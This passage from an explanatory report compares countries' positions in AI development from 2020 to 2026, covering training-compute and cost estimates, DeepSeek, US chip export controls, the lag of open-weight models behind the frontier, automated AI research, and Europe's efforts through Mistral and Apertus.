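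There is little sign so far that other countries are recruiting the Chinese graduates turned away by tighter American rules. The share of Chinese graduates working in the United States fell from 31.8% in 2022 to 21.2% in 2025, and the share working in all other foreign countries also fell, from 11.6% to 10.1%. Most of those who might once have gone to the United States stayed in China.

Some small places have nonetheless built strong groups. Singapore had nearly as many of the 2025 NeurIPS authors as the United Kingdom. In Zeki's data, it has more AI authors and inventors per person than any country except Switzerland. Praas and colleagues also highlight the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, founded in 2019. A new university can evidently become visible at the leading conference within six years, though development of the largest models has meanwhile moved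 to companies.

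## 2020 to 2026: Large models raise the cost of entry and Chinese developers close in

China published about three times as many AI papers as the United States in 2025, but American developers released 50 of that year's notable models and Chinese developers 30, by Stanford HAI's count. Different countries lead in papers and in models because the two require different resources. A few researchers with a good idea and borrowed chips can write a paper that thousands of others cite. But since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers have improved language models largely by training bigger networks on more text, and few universities or countries can now afford the computing power that the best models need.

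Building a model that comes close to the world's best has proved far cheaper than building the best one, so the choice between these aims matters a great deal for a late entrant.

### Who makes the notable models

South Korea had five notable models in 2025, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Europe therefore had two, fewer than the four that Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to. The shares of these seven places give an HHI of about 4,300, compared with about 1,700 for AI papers and more than 5,600 for patents.

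Stanford HAI's website gives different totals, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, perhaps because Epoch AI updated its list between the two counts. The American lead is about 1.7 to 1 in both.

Stanford HAI sorts 95 models by sector. Companies alone produced over 90% of them, universities and companies together produced five, and a university alone produced one. OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, which together make up over 40% of the total. LG's research laboratory had four, presumably four of South Korea's five.

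### What a training run costs

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Many leading companies keep this number secret, so Epoch AI estimates it. Its researchers can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, or count the operations a model of a given size needs to process its training data. If they lack the details for both methods, they estimate the figure by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose total FLOP they know.

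A common rule of thumb for counting the operations is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that V3, its December 2024 model, uses 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

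DeepSeek's technical report also gives the running time as 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. An H800 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the chips could have done about 10²⁵ operations in that time. The two methods agree if the chips ran at about a third of that speed, which is plausible for a large training run.

Analysts estimate training costs by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, V3's training cost $5.576 million. Applying V3's cost per operation to other models gives a rough estimate of their training costs. The table below uses Epoch AI's estimates of computing power and includes each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

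| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Rough cost at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 | $35 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | $7 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | $850 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | $110 million |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.9 | $25 million |
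| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | $10 million |

These costs leave out salaries, data, experiments and failed runs. GPT-4 probably cost more than the table shows, because its developers had less efficient chips. Epoch AI calls its computing estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

Even so, the differences are too large to be explained by errors alone. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored slightly higher. Methods improve quickly, so a developer who arrives later needs less computing power for the same result. Grok 4 may also have taken an unusually large amount of computing power for its score, since GPT-5 did better with about an eighth as much.

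### Where the computing power is

The United States received about 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, China about 10%, and all other countries together about 18%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter.

Epoch AI bases these estimates mainly on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, so the records show where most of them go next. According to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip it received was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

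Customs records probably miss most of the chips that Chinese companies make at home, but these are still few. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a forecast that Huawei would produce the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 B300s, a powerful Nvidia chip, in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The records also count smuggled chips towards the wrong country, and Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres.

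Other estimates of the American advantage over China range from about five to one in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* to nine to one in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to what any one developer there can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It argues that the computing power in a single project matters most, so a government that pooled its country's chips could compete with a richer country whose companies work separately.

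A small country with a thousandth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have had the equivalent of about 17,000 H100s, based on Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million worldwide. The H100 is a standard Nvidia chip, about as fast as the H800. If all of the country's chips worked on one model at a third of their maximum speed, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take almost three years, while one as large as Kimi K2.5's would take about 12 days.

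The country would also have to keep buying chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months, so if a country buys the same amount every year, its share shrinks quickly.

### DeepSeek tests the barrier

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivaling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after the first public closed model with an equal or better score.

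Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, says in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and two to three months behind after its breakthrough. This probably exaggerates the jump. A month before DeepSeek released R1, its V3 model already scored 94.1 on the research firm SemiAnalysis's composite of four benchmarks, close to the 95.5 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o had come out about seven months before V3.

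DeepSeek published both models' weights and a detailed account of how it trained them. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts that uses only a few at a time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves much computation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, which chips can process faster.

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics and programming, software checked the answers, and training strengthened the patterns that had led to correct answers. An experimental version learned to write long chains of reasoning and correct its own mistakes without first training on worked examples. DeepSeek added some examples for the final version, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

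Much of the press coverage focused on V3's training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek cautioned in its report that this figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries and, because it assumes the chips were rented, the price of buying them. The further training that turned V3 into R1 was a separate expense, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

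The company also started with substantial resources that a newcomer would lack. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for earlier work. For V3, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would take about 57 days of continuous use to reach the published number of chip-hours. It had already built several models and had a large team of researchers, most of them trained in China.

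R1 is therefore good evidence that a company can get close to the frontier without the budget of OpenAI or Google, but much weaker evidence that a country with few chips and few experienced engineers could do the same for $6 million.

Other Chinese developers soon caught up with DeepSeek. China Daily, a state newspaper, names Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as serious rivals. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports in *Two Loops* (2026) that China's leading laboratories have, with some exceptions, published the details of their models. That helps developers in other countries learn from them as well.

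### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and of advanced AI chips since 2022, and it tightened the chip rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed for China with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. The 2023 rules banned the H800 too.

The controls have clearly affected which chips China has. Its average chip is weaker than the average elsewhere, and Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. But part of China's shortage arises because its developers have less money, as Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.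 Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

Smuggling has weakened the controls, though by how much is uncertain. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, since smugglers would have reason to hide such shipments when they leave Malaysia. It isn't proof, because countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. The difference is about 4% of Microsoft's AI spending in 2025, so this route alone could not have closed the gap in computing power.

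The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to judge, because nobody knows how good those models would have been with more chips. The best ones have stayed within several months of the American frontier since early 2025. Some people take this as a sign that the controls have failed, but the controls may instead have kept Chinese developers from overtaking American ones or encouraged them to find cheaper methods.

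The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that Chinese developers keep up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It attributes their steady lag of a few months to the time it takes to copy an American model and release the result, and says the American lead would be far larger without copying.

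Distillation happens, but the steady lag is poor evidence of how much it contributes. Developers who read the same papers, hire similar people and buy chips a little later would also stay a few months behind. A better test would be whether Chinese models do worse on skills that are hard to copy from another model's answers.

Some supporters of stricter rules also have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a commanding lead for democracies by 2028. It warns that the "window of opportunity" to do this may close. Research on late entrants uses the phrase in almost the opposite sense.

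American rules can affect other late entrants too. In January 2025 the United States announced caps on the AI computing power that most countries could import. It later withdrew them, but a country planning its own large model could still face new ones. Such a country also depends on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

### How many months behind?

By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Raschka looks for the first public closed model that matched a model's score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in December, scored 368.

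The gap depends on the day it is calculated. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. It grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
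| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend, but the leading open-weight developers are now Chinese. The best American open-weight model in December, Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Other estimates use different tests. Barry used Epoch AI's measure of hacking skills in October 2026 for *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another index from Artificial Analysis. Dan Wang gives an overall judgement in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, but he compares American and Chinese laboratories, not closed and open-weight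 models.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability, mid-2026 | 2–3.5 months |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
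| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | 7 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Overall judgement, November 2026 | 6–9 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. Developers can practise for a public benchmark, whose questions anyone can read, but not for a private one. The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones somewhat overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Copying from American models could produce the same pattern if developers copied mainly the skills that public benchmarks test.

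Barry and Raschka also measured different models. The best open-weight model Barry tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had not come out yet. Some of the difference between three months and six or seven may therefore reflect a better model rather than a particular weakness in hacking. AISI's results suggest that the gap in hacking is narrowing. It was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

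Even a single index leaves a lot of room for error. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, which is lower than the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed the lower figure in August 2025, and the upper figure almost equals the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in the same week as Kimi K2.6. If the range is taken literally, Kimi K2.6 could have been anywhere from eight months behind to about level. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the margins for nearly all the models extend further above their scores than below them, which suggests that the scores share much of the error.

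Gaps in scores can also change differently from gaps in time. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. Such percentages depend heavily on the test, since scores bunch together when questions are too easy for the best models. A new release can also immediately widen the gap again. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the highest ECI score from 169 to 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

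Artificial Analysis's indexes rank Kimi K3.1 Pro differently. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model initially placed second in the world on the Intelligence Index with 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 53. On the Progress Index, which Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about level with Claude Fable 5.1.

All these estimates except perhaps Wang's compare publicly available models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it only on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, and R1 came out between those dates. Raschka's method compares models by their public release dates, so OpenAI's real lead when R1 came out was larger than 130 days suggests.

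Chinese companies can hold back models as well, and outsiders don't know which country's unreleased models are better. A hidden American lead is more likely because American companies have more chips. Unreleased models matter most if companies can use them to build the next generation, because a hidden lead would then keep growing.

### Will automated AI research widen the gap?

Leading companies now use AI for part of their own AI research. If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, whoever is ahead could pull further ahead. Parrack adds that computing power would then become more valuable, because a country with more chips could run more automated researchers and more experiments at once.

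OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on automating AI research. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers put in.

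A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1 / (1 − 0.46), or 1.85, times as fast, so these numbers do not show that research as a whole has doubled in speed. The real speedup is probably smaller, because OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over to agents.

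OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from rising as fast as its measures of activity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. The agents still needed human help with more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did little high-level planning.

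The main reason to doubt that leaders will pull away is that followers get similar tools soon afterwards. Anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and better closed models are available to rent by credit card. Advanced hacking skills, for example, have spread quickly. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If AI agents can help an American company design a better model, similar agents should be able to help a Korean or Emirati one a few months later.

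Followers also benefit from methods that others have already found, as the low cost of Kimi K2.5 suggests. This advantage would shrink if leaders became more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 released no training code. Some useful knowledge also comes from having many customers. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which outsiders can't copy from a published paper. Lambert thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

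The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the best models improve by one point a month, a follower four months behind is four points behind. If AI doubles the pace of research for everyone, the same four-month lag amounts to eight points.

So far the published gaps do not show the leaders pulling away. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate between March and October 2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier when it was released in November than Kimi K3 had been at its release. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, which could be an early sign of acceleration, though Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is one data point. Such figures exist for only a few months, and better research tools may take longer than that to have a visible effect.

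Cost could exclude small countries even if the tools spread freely. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A 50-person laboratory with the same usage per person would pay about $30 million a year, more than five times what DeepSeek reported for training V3.

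## 2018 to 2026: Europe loses ground and tries to recover

The countries of today's EU published more AI papers than either the United States or China in 2000, but EU developers released only one of the notable models of 2025. The EU probably published around a third more AI papers in 2025 than in 2015, but its share of the world total nearly halved because output elsewhere grew much faster.

As Chinese research expanded, the German and British shares of papers in all sciences fell almost as much as their shares of AI papers, so most of this relative decline isn't specific to AI. Europe's shortage of leading models needs a different explanation.

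### The EU, Britain and Switzerland

Figures for "Europe" often combine countries with very different records. In 2018, six of the 20 institutions with the most papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning were European, and none were Chinese. But only two of the six, France's INRIA and Germany's Max Planck Society, are in today's EU. The other four are Oxford and Cambridge in Britain, and ETH Zurich and EPFL in Switzerland.

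Britain's share of AI papers has fallen by about two thirds since 2000, more than the EU's, though it still publishes roughly 40% more AI papers per person than the EU. Britain specialised in deep learning after 2012, while most of the EU countries in Klinger and colleagues' study became less specialised in it. Its best-known laboratory, DeepMind, was founded in London in 2010 but has belonged to Google, an American company, since 2014. DeepMind later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of the laboratory's researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

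Switzerland has about nine million people and more AI authors and inventors per person than any other country in Zeki's data, but it produced no notable model in 2025. Neither Britain nor Switzerland is now in the EU, so they are useful comparisons for testing claims that EU rules or institutions are to blame for Europe's position.

### Five proposed causes

Among the explanations for Europe's lost ground, low private investment and scarce computing power are supported by the most data. There is some evidence that the departure of researchers matters, while the claims that national borders and regulation hold Europe back are mainly assertion.

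Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) summarises an annual report by Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm. American AI companies had received $109 billion of private investment by October 2025, or 81% of the world total for the year. EU companies had received $8 billion and Chinese companies $5 billion, although Chinese models were much closer to the frontier than European ones.

One likely reason is that private investment counts miss much of what companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba can fund its own models, and a hedge fund backed DeepSeek. Europe has few technology companies that rich, so the lack of a Google or an Alibaba may have hurt it more than a shortage of venture capital.

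The United States also has 17 times as much AI supercomputing capacity as the EU and nine times as much as China, according to the same report. China therefore has almost twice as much as the EU. Public bodies such as universities controlled 60% of capacity worldwide in 2019 but now control less than 20%. This hurts Europe, which relies heavily on public supercomputers. Companies can afford $7 billion systems, while the largest government projects cost about $600 million.

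Scarce computing power can help explain why Europe has few large models, but not why its share of papers fell, since most papers need little computing. The shortage is also partly a result of falling behind, because companies with successful models attract the money to buy more chips.

In Ma and Yang's NeurIPS data, Europe keeps 60% of the leading researchers who took their first degree there, compared with 89% for the United States. Researchers may leave because the best-equipped employers are already elsewhere, but American companies have kept some talent in Europe by opening laboratories there. One of the three founders of the French AI company Mistral came from Google DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta's Paris laboratory.

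The argument about borders is that 27 governments fund 27 research systems, none large enough to compete. National governments are still the largest source of research money in the EU, as Science|Business points out. But the borders were there in 2000, when Europe led, so they can't explain the decline alone. They may plausibly have started to matter when leading models became too expensive for national budgets, but nobody has shown how much of the gap this explains.

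Regulation as an explanation for Europe's lag has a similar problem with timing. The EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, but its AI Act entered into force in 2024, after American companies had led in large models for several years. Britain is outside the AI Act and has not done noticeably better, although the comparison is imperfect because Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law when it left. Strict rules may still discourage investors or limit training data, and the Swiss model Apertus is some evidence of the latter.

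### What the EU promised and what it has built

In its coordinated plan of December 2018, the European Commission set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment over the following decade. The EU's auditors found in 2024 that the investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, and that the Commission had few means of coordinating national governments.

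Recent programmes concentrate on computing centres. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The EU and national governments would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, but only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened. The Commission wants the centres running by mid-2028 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*).

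| Project | What was announced | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites, about €30 billion | Bidding opened in July |
| AI factories | 19 smaller sites attached to supercomputers | Already receiving EU funds |
| JUPITER, Germany | Europe's first exascale supercomputer | Operating |
| Alice Recoque, France | Europe's second exascale supercomputer | Due in 2027 |
| GenAI4EU | €700 million of calls for research on generative AI | Calls launched by October 2025 |

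An exascale computer can do at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. JUPITER ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys these machines. The list somewhat overstates Europe's position in AI computing, because it uses a test designed for scientific computing and many companies don't enter their AI clusters.

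The gigafactory budget looks tight. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed €722 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips, or about €52,000 a chip (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). At that price, the 700,000 chips for seven gigafactories would cost €37 billion, not including buildings or electricity. Larger buyers may get a discount and prices may fall, but the EU could easily end up with fewer than seven sites.

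According to Stan, the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI computing power. But at the pace Epoch AI reports, the computing power the world adds each quarter grows sixfold in two years, so the EU's share could be smaller in 2028 than it is now unless European companies also build a great deal. The whole €30 billion is less than half of what Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

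National plans add to these sums. In February 2025, France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, more than three times the gigafactory budget, but announced investments can take years to produce working computers.

The EU's programmes for AI in science are much smaller. In October 2025 the Commission published strategies for using AI in industry and in science. In the science strategy, it set aside €600 million to give scientists access to computing power and aimed to raise the EU's yearly research spending on AI to more than €3 billion. Science|Business notes that the bloc's total spending is unclear because so much of the money is national.

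### Britain's stops and starts

Britain announced an AI "sector deal" worth nearly £1 billion in 2018, with money from government and industry. But in August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of plans for large computers, including an exascale machine in Edinburgh. Five months later it promised to expand public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030, and in June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million.

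Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, opened in July 2025. If all its chips worked on one model at a third of their maximum speed, they could do a training run as large as Kimi K2.5's in about 37 days. A run as large as Grok 4's would take almost nine years. Britain therefore has enough public computing power to train a model like the cheaper Chinese ones, but only by turning away the many researchers who share the machine.

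### Mistral

Mistral is Europe's most serious attempt to build leading general-purpose models. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and the other investors included Nvidia, American venture capital firms and the government of Luxembourg. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes the round as the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Mistral was still worth far less than its American rivals (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*).

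The company's best model, Mistral Large 4, came out as a preview on 6 October 2026. It is a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at each step. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

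These details suggest that the training run took roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the estimate assumes that 4,000 chips ran at a third of that speed for 60 days. The true number could be half or twice that estimate, since Mistral may have used its chips less efficiently or done some of the work at lower precision. The estimate is about three times the figure for Kimi K2.5 and a thirtieth of the figure for Grok 4.

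Mistral planned to let developers, security specialists and government authorities test the preview for about three weeks before releasing the weights. Further training during that time raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The weights were public by 29 October.

Mistral claims that Large 4 competes with the strongest open models in the world and clearly beats every open-weight model from the United States or Europe. This self-assessment was soon out of date, because within a week Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier, so Large 4 was further behind on the same index. If Mistral is right about its American rivals, the gap might be about six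 months or less, but that estimate depends on Mistral's October claim and on models that keep changing.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. This pitch does not rely on having the best model, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off or read its data. Mistral says it has more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus and HSBC. But it still needs American chips, and customers who only want control over their data can download a stronger Chinese model.

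### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 as a public model that anyone could inspect and adapt. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". According to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), another purpose is to train specialists, because few students elsewhere get to work on a modern model.

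The first version came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, using up to 4,096 chips. About 40% of the text was not in English. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the data preparation scripts. Most open-weight developers, including Mistral, keep their training data private.

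The team also followed unusually strict rules on data. Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask AI companies not to collect their pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues respected the requests in place in January 2025 and also applied them to older copies of the same sites. They used a "Goldfish" training method to stop the model from reciting its sources. This method leaves some tokens out of the calculation that corrects the model, so it never learns a whole passage word for word. It worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times.

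| | Mistral Large 4 | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | October 2026 | September 2025 |
| Parameters used at each step | 49 billion | 70 billion |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 70 billion |
| Rough training compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Languages in training | More than 160 | More than 1,800 |
| Published | Weights | Weights, code and data scripts |
| Distance from the frontier | More than three months | About two years at launch |

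The two-year estimate comes from Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). It is one engineer's judgement, but the 70-billion-parameter model also scored well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning on the Apertus team's own benchmarks. It did better on multilingual benchmarks, where Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it beat all other fully open models and some open-weight ones.

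A shortage of computing power does not explain the gap. The 6*ND* rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for the larger Apertus model. That is nearly twice as much as DeepSeek used for V3 nine months earlier, and slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which came out four months after Apertus. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports that the initiative, the wider programme behind Apertus, started with more than 10 million chip-hours. That is over three times what V3 needed.

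Several other differences could explain it. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, so it gets less out of each operation than a mixture-of-experts model can. It also spreads its training over far more languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that a truly open model must give up some data and performs worse as a result. DeepSeek had also built several earlier models and used reinforcement learning heavily. Nobody has separated these effects, but experience and method evidently matter a lot once a country has a few thousand chips.

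Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026. It can process images and audio, reason before it answers and handle texts of up to 262,144 tokens, four times as long as the previous version could. Swissinfo's reporters found mixed results among Apertus users. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, a task that suits the model well because the documents are sensitive and in several languages. But Liip, a digital agency that tested the model in a search tool for Zurich residents, has not used it for clients. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor but still added claims that the sources did not support.

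Apertus has passed four million downloads, and its community manager knows of at least 70 outside deployments. The deployments are better evidence of use, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027. The team already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power for AI, so a much larger model would leave less for other research.

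### Can Europe lead without the best models?

One reading is that Europe has fallen behind the frontier and is unlikely to catch up soon. Its best model is months behind, its computing programme will not deliver before 2028, and the cost of competing keeps rising. Air Street Capital projects that by 2030 the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion and hold two million chips, 20 times the minimum for a gigafactory. Even in open models, Chinese developers have overtaken Mistral, which was popular in 2024.

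Others think Europe should focus less on the frontier and more on fields where it is already strong. ASML, a Dutch company that invests in Mistral, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so every leading AI developer depends on it. AlphaFold came from London, and Denmark has a niche in AI patents for wind power. A hospital or a translation office may also gain more from a model suited to its work than from one that scores a few points higher on a benchmark.

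The evidence on general-purpose models favors the first reading. Good examples support the second, but they can't show that Europe as a whole uses AI better than the United States or China. The second reading also assumes that Europeans will be able to buy or download good models from abroad. If American companies restricted access and Chinese ones stopped publishing their weights, European users would have to rely on Mistral's models, whose lag of several months would matter much more than it does today.

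## 2023 to 2026: South Korea, the Gulf states, India and others try to enter

In the summer of 2026 Motif Technologies, a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 employees, released what was then the best open-weight model from outside China. The computing cost about $15 million, including experiments, according to Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. Weeks later the government dropped Motif from its contest to build a national model, and by October it had decided that the contest was too small for its ambitions.

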